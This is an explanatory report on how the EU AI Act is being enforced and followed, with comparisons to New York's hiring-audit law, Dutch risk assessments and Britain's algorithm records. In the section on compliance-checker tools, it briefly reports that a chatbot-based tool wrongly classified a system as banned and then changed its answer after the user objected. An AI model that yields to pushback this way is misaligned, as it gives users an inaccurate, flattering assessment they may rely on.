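Article 77 lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documents about the use of high-risk systems in Annex III areas when they need them for their work. If the documents are not enough, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test.

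The Omnibus changed how fundamental rights authorities, such as equality bodies, get documents. Originally, they could request any documentation directly and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now they apply to that authority, which must give them access and, if necessary, get the documents from the provider or deployer. This spares deployers several requests for the same file. But an equality body investigating discriminatory hiring software now depends on another authority, and has nobody to ask in a country that has not appointed one.

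Approved consumer organisations can enforce the AI Act in court without going through the authorities, because Article 110 adds it to the laws covered by the EU directive on representative actions. They can seek compensation for affected consumers or an order to stop the breach. The directive covers breaches by traders that harm consumers, so it could be used against a bank that scores borrowers, but probably not against a public benefits office or an employer that screens job applicants.

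### How ready are the member states?

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. Marcelin counted eight notified contact points in March 2026. That number may overstate readiness, because an undated version of the European Commission's list, *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, also has eight but marks those of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain as awaiting a final national decision. The Commission can open infringement proceedings against countries that miss the deadline.

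The Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, made a fuller count on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had designated both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which appoints the bodies that test high-risk systems before sale. Another 12 had made partial progress, such as a draft law or an announcement, and six had designated neither. All 27 countries had named their fundamental rights bodies.

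The institute's country notes also show what kind of body each government has chosen to lead or coordinate the work:

| Lead authority | Designated by June 2026 | Proposed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Communications or network regulator | Cyprus, Finland, Lithuania, Slovenia | Czech Republic, Germany, Portugal, Romania, Sweden |
| Digital, AI or cybersecurity body | Denmark, Italy, Malta, Spain | Poland, Slovakia |
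| Consumer protection authority | – | France, Latvia |
| Data protection authority | – | Luxembourg; the Netherlands, jointly with its digital infrastructure inspectorate |
| Government minister | Hungary, Ireland | – |

Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had not designated any authority, although Austria and Belgium were expected to choose their telecoms regulators.

Few governments have put their data protection authority in charge of enforcing the AI Act. Denmark and Malta have given theirs a share of the supervision, and Slovakia plans to. Under the French bill, the consumer protection authority would coordinate supervision, not the CNIL. The regulators with the most experience of cookie cases will therefore often have only a secondary role in supervising deployers, mainly in policing, migration and justice.

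The Act requires authorities to be independent and impartial, but in Hungary a minister will supervise deployers that include other parts of the government. Ireland has spread supervision across 15 existing bodies and planned to have a new National AI Office replace its minister as contact point by August 2026.

*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026), a later survey, shows countries further along in setting up enforcement. It lists 72 bodies, 41 of them market surveillance authorities, in 30 countries (the EU members, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and finds that about two-thirds of the countries divide the work among several bodies. But it classifies countries by their chosen model, even where the law was still in draft in June, so it gives little indication of which bodies can already investigate. It also counts the Netherlands as centralised, whereas a Dutch draft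 law of April 2026 proposes ten sectoral authorities.

Denmark shows that a formal designation can be misleading. The Future of Life Institute counts it among the nine countries that were ready, because a law in force since August 2025 names three authorities. Yet on 6 August 2026, four days after the transparency duties took effect, the ministry responsible said it was still working on designating supervisors, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). A bill on supervision had lapsed because of the March election, and the government planned to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. The 2025 law probably covers only the parts of the Act that already applied in August 2025.

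Johan Busse, chair of Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The Danish industry association's digital director, Andreas Holbak Espersen, also objected, arguing that companies cannot postpone their own compliance and should be able to expect authorities that can guide them. Danish deployers had no confirmed supervisor to turn to, whereas Danish websites had official guidance on cookies.

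Designation also doesn't show whether an authority has enough resources. Neither survey includes staff numbers or budgets, although the Act requires states to give their authorities adequate money, people and infrastructure. The Commission must examine those resources in an evaluation due by 2 August 2028, eight months after the Annex III duties begin.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

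Slow designation and missing technical standards were two reasons for the Omnibus. A harmonised standard turns a general legal requirement, such as one on risk management, into specific steps. If a provider follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement.

The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

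Deployers need these standards less directly than providers do. An employer could appoint a competent overseer or keep logs without them. But Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which would have been hard if the provider had not yet worked out what its product had to do. It was therefore reasonable to delay the deployer duties along with the provider duties, though the simpler deployer duties could perhaps have been delayed for less time.

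Unlike critics who want faster enforcement, Raposo (2026) rejects the reform in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* because she considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks that the EU only bought itself time and that the same problems will return in December 2027. Her criticism partly holds for deployers, because the Omnibus left most of the Article 26 duties in place and mainly changed when they begin.

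The Omnibus, which postponed the Annex III duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before they would have applied. An organisation that had prepared on time had already spent money that a less careful competitor could put off spending for another 16 months.

### The first four months

Since August 2026, public enforcement of the AI Act has concentrated on the developers of the largest models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission's first major test as one involving these developers. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, Uuk reports. By October, the Commission had already faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026).

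National authorities have been less visible. On 18 November, member states compared their experience of market surveillance, banned practices and AI literacy at a meeting of the European AI Board. Some supervision has therefore probably begun, but no deployer has been publicly named.

The lack of reported cases after four months is weak evidence either way, since even the CNIL's quick case against Google in 2020 took about nine months. Most of the AI Act's enforcement chapter, including the right to complain, has applied only since 2 August 2026, although authorities could in principle fine deployers for banned practices from 2 August 2025. Small cases may also go unnoticed, because Article 99 requires member states only to report their fines to the Commission once a year, whereas the AI Office must publish its decisions and name the companies.

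## What has been observed so far of compliance with the AI Act?

No authority seems to have named a deployer in an enforcement case yet, so the evidence on compliance with the AI Act comes mostly from researchers. In August 2026, about a third of the deepfakes they found on sensitive topics on four large social media platforms carried an AI label. This figure doesn't measure how many deployers comply, because many people who post deepfakes have no legal duty to label them. Other studies cover companies that develop AI systems, people who publish AI models, or makers of compliance tools. The clearest public record of deployers themselves is a list of organisations that have signed a voluntary code of practice, but signing it shows only intent.

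### Deepfake labels on social media

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac et al., 2026) analyses 10,722 public posts collected from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026 using 20 search words. Fifteen of the words, such as "flood", "war" and "trump", relate to topics on which false images could harm the public. The other five, such as "deepfake", find posts that are openly about AI. The researchers themselves then examined 500 of the posts, using the definition of a deepfake in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026.

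Under the guidelines, that definition covers content that resembles something that could plausibly exist, even if it doesn't copy a real person or event. A photorealistic video of an invented flood therefore counts as a deepfake if viewers would take it for genuine.

Of the 500 posts, 75 were deepfakes, including 43 of the 400 that came from the sensitive search words. Fourteen of those 43 (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels. With so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, if the 43 were a random sample. The median deepfake had 160,000 views.

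Deepfakes are also hard to identify. At least two researchers judged each post separately, and before discussion their agreement on the main questions was only moderate to substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 to 0.69 for most posts, where 0 is chance-level and 1 is perfect agreement). They counted a post as AI-made only if it showed clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

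On 21 September the researchers also tested how well the platforms detect AI content. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools, uploaded them from an empty account with default settings, and looked for labels 24 hours later. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable mark. Instagram labelled 14 of its 17 uploads, while X labelled only seven.

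Labelling seems to be improving. In an earlier upload test by the publication Indicator in 2026, Instagram labelled only 14% of the files, though that test used fewer AI tools. On YouTube, labels became much more common among posts uploaded from July 2026, probably because of a detection system that YouTube introduced in May, before the AI Act's transparency duties applied.

### Why a missing label is not always a breach

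Article 50(4) of the AI Act binds the deployer, meaning whoever used an AI system to make the deepfake. The platform where the video is posted is normally not the deployer. Platforms' labels relate to the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent marking among the ways very large platforms can reduce risks to society. Rijsbosch and colleagues state that they did not assess legal compliance.

The sample includes posts uploaded since August 2023, but the labelling duty had applied for only about four weeks when it was collected. Many of the 29 unlabelled deepfakes may therefore be too old to need a label.

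The exemption for personal, non-professional use excludes another unknown number of deepfakes. Santos and Castellanos (2026), who work for the human rights organisation WITNESS, consider it the most consequential exemption in *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect*, because it covers privately made deepfakes that go viral. They expect authorities to struggle to check such grey areas as fast as AI content spreads. For example, a profile page seldom shows whether its owner regularly earns money from deepfakes.

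A deployer may also have added a label that has since disappeared. Santos and Castellanos point out that labels are easily lost when people edit and re-share a file. In the upload test, the platforms removed most of the machine-readable marks. The account that posts a clip also may not belong to the person who made it.

A label also does not prove that the deployer complied, because the platform may have added it. On Instagram and TikTok, the two platforms where the researchers could tell who had added a label, users had added about 40% of the AI labels. If that share also held for the 14 labelled deepfakes, users would have labelled only about six of the 43 deepfakes (13%) themselves. Some users may have disclosed the use of AI in another way, such as text in the picture.

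Professional accounts might label more carefully than private ones, since only they risk a fine. But they might also label less, because some user studies have found that people engage less with posts that carry an AI label. The rate among deployers could therefore be higher or lower than 33%. Researchers who crawl websites for cookies have an easier task, because they know which organisation runs the site and that the rule applies to it.

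Official data do not fill this gap. Platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database. In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) analysed about 153 million of these reports, all on synthetic media and filed between September 2023 and April 2026. Only about 1.42 million (0.9%) recorded a label, while almost 130 million recorded a removal. Facebook and Instagram filed about 98% of the reports, so the figures mostly reflect how their owner, Meta, reports its decisions. Sekwenz cautions that the figures cannot show how often platforms label content without reporting it.

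### Marks in images and text

Unlabelled deepfakes would be easier to find if every AI-made file contained a mark that software could read. Article 50(2) requires providers to embed one, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Tests in August and September therefore included files from providers whose deadline had not yet passed.

*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators more than a year before the AI Act's marking duty applied. The researchers asked each generator for a picture of a PhD student and a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, or for a substitute if it refused. They searched the images, the documentation and any public code for marks. Nineteen generators (38%) put a machine-readable mark in at least some of their images. Eight of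 the ten companies that had built their own model did so, but companies that used another company's model often did not pass on that model's mark.

Nine generators (18%) put a visible label on the image. Users could remove it in five of these, for instance by paying for a subscription, so four (8%) always labelled their output. The researchers treat the company behind such an app as both its provider and its deployer. However, when a business uses the app to make a deepfake for its own purposes, the business is the deployer. With 46 of the 50 generators, it would have had to add a label itself or choose to keep a removable one. The audit therefore provides little evidence of how deployers behave, but it shows that most tools left the labelling to them. The researchers published their detection software, so anyone can repeat the test now that the providers' deadline has passed.

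Text is harder to check. Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini assistant since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that every Claude model released after 2 August would watermark its text too. The method makes the model slightly more likely to choose words selected with a secret key, so that a detector with the same key can count them.

Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, point out that outsiders cannot check either company's claims about the quality or durability of its watermark, because the companies control the keys and settings. So they tested the published version of Google's method on two freely available models. In prose, the watermark affected quality no more than changing the model's random starting point did. In computer code, it lowered the share of correct answers by at most three percentage points, but the detector did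 little better than chance.

The public watermark detector that Anthropic has promised would help readers only a little in checking whether deployers meet their duty to label text on matters of public interest. The watermark also appears in text that a person wrote and a model only edited. A detector could show that a news article had passed through Claude, but not whether an editor had reviewed it, and a reviewed article may need no label.

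### Who has signed the code of practice

The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, sets out specific measures for meeting the marking and labelling duties. Providers can sign one section and deployers the other. On 18 November 2026, the European Commission listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The provider section had 103 signatures and the deployer section had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both.

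Organisations that sign the code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance in every member state, while others have to show that their own measures are adequate. Each market surveillance authority assesses those measures separately, according to the European Commission.

The deployers on the list include Lufthansa, the energy company Iberdrola, the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania, the European Court of Auditors, and news sites from Greece and Lithuania. The list has 219 entries but somewhat fewer separate organisations, because 14 entries are local offices of the advertising networks McCann and Universal Media. Several other signatories seem to be consultancies that advise on AI rules, so signing may also advertise their services.

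The 219 signatures may not be few, even though the EU has millions of businesses, because a firm that never publishes deepfakes or AI-written news has no reason to sign. Nobody knows how many firms publish such content. The signatories probably already planned to comply, so a test of their labels would overstate compliance among deployers in general.

### Responsibility on paper

Publishers of AI models rarely mention the AI Act, and when they do, they usually write about who is responsible. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models, in September 2026. Of more than four million description pages, 1,394 (0.033%) mentioned the Act, including 1,012 for models, 211 for datasets and 171 for applications.

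Two researchers sorted the mentions by hand. In 1,128 cases (81%) they found a statement, often only a sentence or a paragraph long, that claimed compliance or assigned responsibility for it. Few publishers explained how they had complied. On nine pages, publishers claimed that the Act did not apply. One of them relied on a computing-power threshold that appears in non-binding Commission guidelines, not in the Act.

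The 0.033% is not a compliance rate, because many of the models are probably experiments that fall under no duty, and a publisher can comply without naming the Act. The study also covers people who publish models, not organisations that use them at work. But some of the statements pass responsibility on to the user. A business that uses such a model learns that EU law applies but gets little help with following it.

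Users have done little to police the publishers either. The researchers found 15 discussions in which somebody alleged a breach of the Act. One person had opened ten of them, and other users reported the posts as spam in three of those ten.

### Automated compliance checkers

A deployer without a lawyer can use free online tools that ask about an AI system and report which rules apply. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, found 45 such tools in September 2025 and chose 12 to study. They wrote six scenarios, including three about deployers: an employer that monitors workers' emotions, an online shop with a chatbot, and a company with a spam filter. They entered all six into the eight tools that use questionnaires and got 48 reports.

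The reports from all eight tools covered the level of risk and the user's obligations. Only four tools' reports identified the user's role, although providers and deployers have very different duties. Only three mentioned AI literacy, a duty that applies to every deployer. One report on the shop's chatbot listed obligations under Article 50(2), which binds providers, even though the shop in that scenario was a deployer.

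Users also got little practical advice. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedging word such as "may", rising to 83% for the Commission's own tool. Some caution is justified because the answer can depend on facts that the tool did not collect, but the reports often did not specify those facts. Ten of the 12 tools covered banned practices and the classification of high-risk systems, but only four or five covered each of the detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as human oversight. In one conversation, a chatbot-based tool wrongly classified a system as banned, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected.

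Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools may create "a false sense of compliance". They infer this risk from the tools' output and did not follow any business that acted on a report. One of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, which suggests that many people use them for a first answer.

### Inside firms

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people in Ireland and the United Kingdom whose employers already used AI in their core business. Ten described having to take other companies' compliance on faith, and five were confused about the effects of the AI Act. Some held the provider accountable for an AI system, while others thought it was unclear who was responsible when several companies had contributed to it. Together with the statements on Hugging Face, this suggests that suppliers and the companies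 that use their AI may each expect the other to deal with the rules.

Interviewees also expected companies to do the legal minimum and described fines as a risk that companies often accept. Some linked this attitude to bonuses that could depend on obtaining a certificate, which gave employees a reason to make sure their systems passed. Audits focused more on whether documents existed than on how good they were. These conditions could lead to formal but not effective compliance under Article 26.

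The researchers recruited the 15 participants through professional networks, and most of the participants worked in technology or IT security. They answered questions about trustworthy AI in general, and their experience of audits came from older rules and standards, so their remarks about fines do not show how companies respond to the AI Act. The researchers did not check the participants' accounts against company records.

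*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) is a closer study of one start-up, which makes training and support software for industry. The lead author, Simon Jarvers, is the firm's AI governance officer. In November 2025, eight members of the development team spent 90 minutes working through 14 requirements of the Act. The firm's products are not high-risk, so it was preparing for most of these requirements voluntarily.

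The team found some of the requirements easy to accept. The firm later concluded from an internal check that the software already told users they were dealing with AI, so the firm only had to document this. The developers also wanted automatic logs to help them trace errors that customers reported, but they rated technical documentation and formal risk management as high effort and low impact. Seven of the eight agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for time and resources.

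Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a requirement seriously when they see how it helps users or their own work, and are likely to treat it as box-ticking when it seems to serve only auditors. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one small firm that already had two international management certificates and a governance officer. Most small deployers have neither. The firm was also considering the duties of a provider. A deployer that buys its software may see less benefit in keeping logs, since the supplier usually fixes the errors.

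### Why readiness surveys are weak evidence

Companies that sell compliance software and advice also survey businesses about how ready they are for the AI Act. They ask deployers directly, but the results deserve little weight. Managers who have thought about the Act are more likely to answer, which makes businesses look better prepared than they are. Respondents describe their own conduct, and many may not know which AI systems their colleagues use. The company running the survey also chooses the questions and gains customers if the results look alarming.

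These biases skew the results in different directions, so adding or subtracting a few points cannot correct for them. A random-sample survey by a statistical office or a university would avoid the problems of selection and commercial interest, but it would still rely on what respondents report, and the cookie crawls showed how far a company's records can differ from its conduct. For AI literacy, such a survey would mostly count training sessions.

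### What the evidence covers

The sources observe different groups, and few of them observe deployers.

| Source | Whom it observes | Date of the data | Deployer duty it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, platform audit | Platforms and everyone who posts on them | August–September 2026 | Deepfake labels |
| Sekwenz | Platforms | September 2023 to April 2026 | Deepfake labels |
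| Rijsbosch and colleagues, image generators | Mostly providers | 2025 | Deepfake labels |
| Nemecek and colleagues | Providers | 2026 | Labels on text |
| European Commission, list of signatories | Providers and deployers that signed | November 2026 | Labels on deepfakes and text |
| Mojica-Hanke and colleagues | Publishers of models, datasets and applications | September 2026 | None directly |
| Tao and colleagues | Compliance checkers | Tools selected in September 2025 | Knowledge of all duties |
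| McCormack and colleagues | 15 practitioners | Published in 2025 | Attitudes to compliance |
| Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos | One developer of AI software | November 2025 | None directly |

Four months after the transparency duties took effect, this evidence shows only that many deepfakes with large audiences have no label, and that an unknown share of them come from people or companies that should have added one. It is not enough to estimate a compliance rate or to make a comparison with the years before August 2026, when deployers had no labelling duty under the Act.

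None of these sources tests compliance with the first deployer duties to take effect (the Article 5 bans and AI literacy), and Article 26 does not apply yet. The start-up's developers and the 15 practitioners give some idea of which duties companies may neglect, but neither group represents the personnel managers and benefits officials who will use bought systems.

Researchers could learn more about deepfake labels by starting with people who are certainly deployers, such as companies that advertise. These companies are acting professionally, so the personal-use exemption cannot apply to them. The Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to keep public archives of advertisements, with dates and advertisers' names. From a sample of advertisements made after 2 August 2026, researchers would know who was responsible and whether the duty applied. They would still have to recognise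 AI-made images by eye, and they would sometimes find that an agency, rather than the advertiser, had made them.

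## How well were rules more like the deployer duties followed?

Three sets of rules resemble the deployer duties more than the cookie rule does. New York City makes employers audit the software that screens job applicants. The GDPR makes organisations assess risky uses of personal data, and the British and Dutch governments ask public bodies to disclose their algorithms. Early results were poor. Researchers found the required audits on the websites of 18 of 391 employers, and Dutch public bodies had not weighed the risks of more than half their AI systems. British departments later published a record for every tool on their lists, but the departments had drawn up those lists themselves. In each case outsiders could not tell how many organisations or systems the rule covered, whereas a crawler can detect which websites set tracking cookies.

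### What New York asks of employers

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023, after the city had postponed it twice. It covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates or to assess staff for promotion in the city. As DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out, they must:

- have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity every year;
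- post a summary of the latest results clearly on a website;
- tell candidates in the city that a tool will assess them, and which qualifications and characteristics it looks at.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination and justifies a closer look. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 may keep using the tool, but it must publish the ratio, which a rejected applicant could use in a lawsuit under federal law.

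The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. Each employer describes its own hiring process and doesn't have to justify that description to anyone in advance, so two employers can use the same software and only one may need an audit.

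### Looking for the audits

*Null Compliance* (2024) describes the first results, five months after the law took effect. The researchers randomly sampled 391 employers from a list made up mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell University graduates, along with large providers of internships. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers checked everything the students collected, then emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything, which turned up two more audits.

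| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The students probably undercounted the notices, because employers may send them to applicants by email or letter and the students did not apply for any jobs. The sample also leans towards professional jobs, so it shows little about warehouses or restaurants.

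The 5% is not a compliance rate. The researchers list seven reasons why a search might find nothing:

- The employer uses no such tool.
- It uses one but has never heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool falls outside the law.
- It is still looking for an auditor.
- It has an audit but prefers not to publish it.
- It sends its notices to applicants directly.
- It has posted the documents where hardly anyone will find them.

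The first reason is lawful, and so is the third if the employer has judged its tool correctly. Most of the others would probably be breaches, but nobody can tell from public information whether the employer has broken the law. The researchers call this "null compliance".

Fourteen of the 267 employers with New York jobs had posted an audit. The compliance rate depends on how many of the 267 the law covered, which is not known. The table gives the rate under different assumptions about that number.

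| Share of the 267 employers that the law covered | Employers covered | Share of those with a posted audit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 52% |
| 25% | 67 | 21% |
| 50% | 134 | 10% |
| 100% | 267 | 5% |

Employers' own answers point to the top of the table. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had stopped using its tools for New York jobs to comply, so a search for documents would find none. But those 23 decided for themselves whether the law applied, and employers with something to hide had little reason to reply.

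Other evidence suggests that some employers withheld audits. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer took down a report that had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It did not reply to the researchers, who point out that it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

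An employer might have good financial reasons for keeping quiet. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 for one violation that lasts a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more. By keeping quiet, the employer would avoid creating evidence against itself, whereas websites that ignore the cookie rule gain advertising revenue.

More audits appeared later. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024 and counted 116. That total may include several audits from one employer, since the law requires a new one every year, and it still does not show how many employers should have published one.

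### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints by the time the research came out. Job seekers rarely learn that a tool has assessed them, and the law doesn't let them sue over a missing audit.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". Auditors had phoned the city's 311 hotline with made-up complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was advised to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The low number of complaints is therefore very weak evidence that employers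 comply.

The auditors also repeated the department's review of the published audits of 32 companies. The department had found one problem, while the auditors identified at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and how the companies had posted the results. Some companies may account for more than one of these potential violations, and nobody has ruled on them. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

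Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of companies with published audits, and the department chose the 32 companies from those lists. So it examined employers that had at least tried to comply and passed over those that had posted nothing. An employer with an imperfect audit therefore took a bigger risk than one with no audit.

Sources disagree about whether the department may investigate on its own initiative. *Null Compliance* states that the law gives it no such power, while the Comptroller's office concluded that it may do so but rarely does. The department told the Comptroller's auditors that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources kept it to a mostly complaint-driven approach. It accepted ten of their 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits.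 It declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints, to find out why so few people complain, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found.

DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, as do Timko and Schmidt, but both predictions come from people at firms that sell employers advice on the law. The department's refusals suggest that employers with no published audit face little more risk of enforcement than before.

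### Risk assessments that stay in the files

The fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act has a precedent in the GDPR's data protection impact assessment. Since 2018, an organisation has had to carry one out before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. It has to describe what it will do with the data, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and its plans to reduce them. It does not have to publish the result, and it must consult the data protection authority only if a high risk remains. The authority therefore has no list of who has done an assessment and no easy way to discover who hasn't.

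In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their AI systems. They reported 433 systems that they were using, were testing or had used in the past. The organisations had not assessed the risks of 54% of these systems, according to the full Dutch report, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*. Among the systems that they themselves rated high-risk, a third had no risk assessment.

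The 54% figure overstates any breach of the GDPR. Only 120 of the 433 systems were in regular use, while 167 were still experiments and the organisations had ended another 141. About two-thirds mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, and many of these would not have needed a data protection impact assessment. The third of high-risk systems without an assessment is more worrying, because lawmakers designed the assessments for such systems. The organisations also reported on themselves, and a completed assessment may still be poor.

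The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) gives a reason why the true figure for high-risk systems may be worse. The organisations chose the risk category themselves, and a low rating spared them work. Ewout Irrgang, the Court's vice-president, warned of this incentive and called for some form of oversight. A system wrongly rated as minimal-risk would not be counted among the high-risk systems that lacked an assessment. As in New York, the organisation that owed the duty also had a say in whether it applied.

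No organisation reported using an AI system of a kind that the AI Act already bans, but a few were not certain whether they did. For 35% of the systems in use, nobody knew whether the system performed as hoped, sometimes because the organisation had never set a goal for it. An organisation that doesn't know this would find it hard to monitor a high-risk system as Article 26 will require.

#### Checks on people who apply for benefits or pay tax

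Dutch authorities also use software to pick out the applications or tax returns that an official should check. In October 2024 the Dutch data protection authority advised that an organisation may select cases this way without special legislation if it meets five conditions. It must test the tool for discrimination beforehand, retest it regularly, and tell people about the selection if a decision follows. A person must contribute meaningfully before any legal consequences arise, and the selection must not have other serious effects on the people it picks out.

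In 2025 two consultancies interviewed public service providers about these conditions. *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026), the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's response to their report, reports mixed results. The providers said an official always examined the file before any decision. They had taken first steps to test for bias but did not yet do so routinely. Their decisions did not mention that software had selected the file, though some providers were preparing to add this.

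Human review may have been the easiest condition to meet, since officials had always handled these files. Testing for bias needs new methods and sometimes sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, that organisations are unsure they may use. Naming the software in each decision means changing letters and computer systems. But human review is also the hardest condition to check through interviews, because an official who approves every suggestion would still count as having reviewed the file. The organisations also said they did not store the selections. This protects people from having a selection stay on their record, but it leaves inspectors little to compare with the officials' decisions.

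The ministry acknowledges that the research was too limited to describe public services in general. The researchers also suspected that some organisations used risk-selection tools without recognising them as such.

One of the GDPR's information duties should be easier to check, because organisations usually fulfil it through the privacy statements on their websites. Yet in a November letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025) admitted, without giving a number, that not every public body that uses personal data for risk selection mentions this in its statement. A citizen who reads the statement cannot tell that something is missing unless she already knows about the software.

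All of this evidence comes from the Dutch public sector, so it does not show whether private companies do better or worse. Dutch public bodies have had strong reasons to be careful that most private deployers lack, including pressure from parliament, a special algorithm unit at the data protection authority and an auditor who can demand answers.

### Britain's algorithm records

The British government created its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. It is a template in which a public body explains how and why it uses an algorithmic tool, and the government publishes the completed records on one website. The standard was voluntary at first, but in February 2024 the government announced that it would become mandatory, and departments began to adopt it in phases from March.

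The duty covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that deal with the public directly. It applies to all government departments, and to other national public bodies that provide public services or deal with the public. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) sets out these limits and how to handle sensitive information. It appeared in December 2024, ten months after the announcement.

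| Date | Records published |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | About 6 |
| January 2025 | 33 |
| Early May 2025 | 59 |
| April 2026 | 125 |

Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The voluntary phase had therefore produced about six records in two and a half years, by May 2024. The legal charity Public Law Project had identified 55 automated government tools by October 2023, according to its *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). This small outside group knew of about nine times as many tools as public bodies had chosen to disclose, though the ratio is imprecise because the two lists have different limits.

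Making the standard mandatory did not immediately produce all the missing records. LBC's *Out-of-date government IT systems ‘hampering public sector adoption of AI’* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained of slow progress when only 33 records existed in January 2025. Elena Hess-Rheingans, the official in charge of getting departments to use the standard, told the Open Government Partnership that ministers' agreement does not mean teams will "immediately submit their ATRS records". Her team drew up a plan to work through the departments and asked each one to list its tools before writing the records.

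The government then gave departments until the end of 2025 to publish a record for every tool they had identified by March of that year that the duty covered. Departments met the deadline, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* and an article on the OECD's AI website, *Designing transparency for government AI*, about work with the British government on the standard.

The government can also withhold funding, which works better than a fine for this purpose. The standard is policy, not law, as the minister Murray (2026) told parliament in *Government Departments*, but a team must commit to publishing a record before it gets a budget for a tool the standard covers. The team makes this commitment when it wants money and the government already knows about the tool, and websites have no comparable stage.

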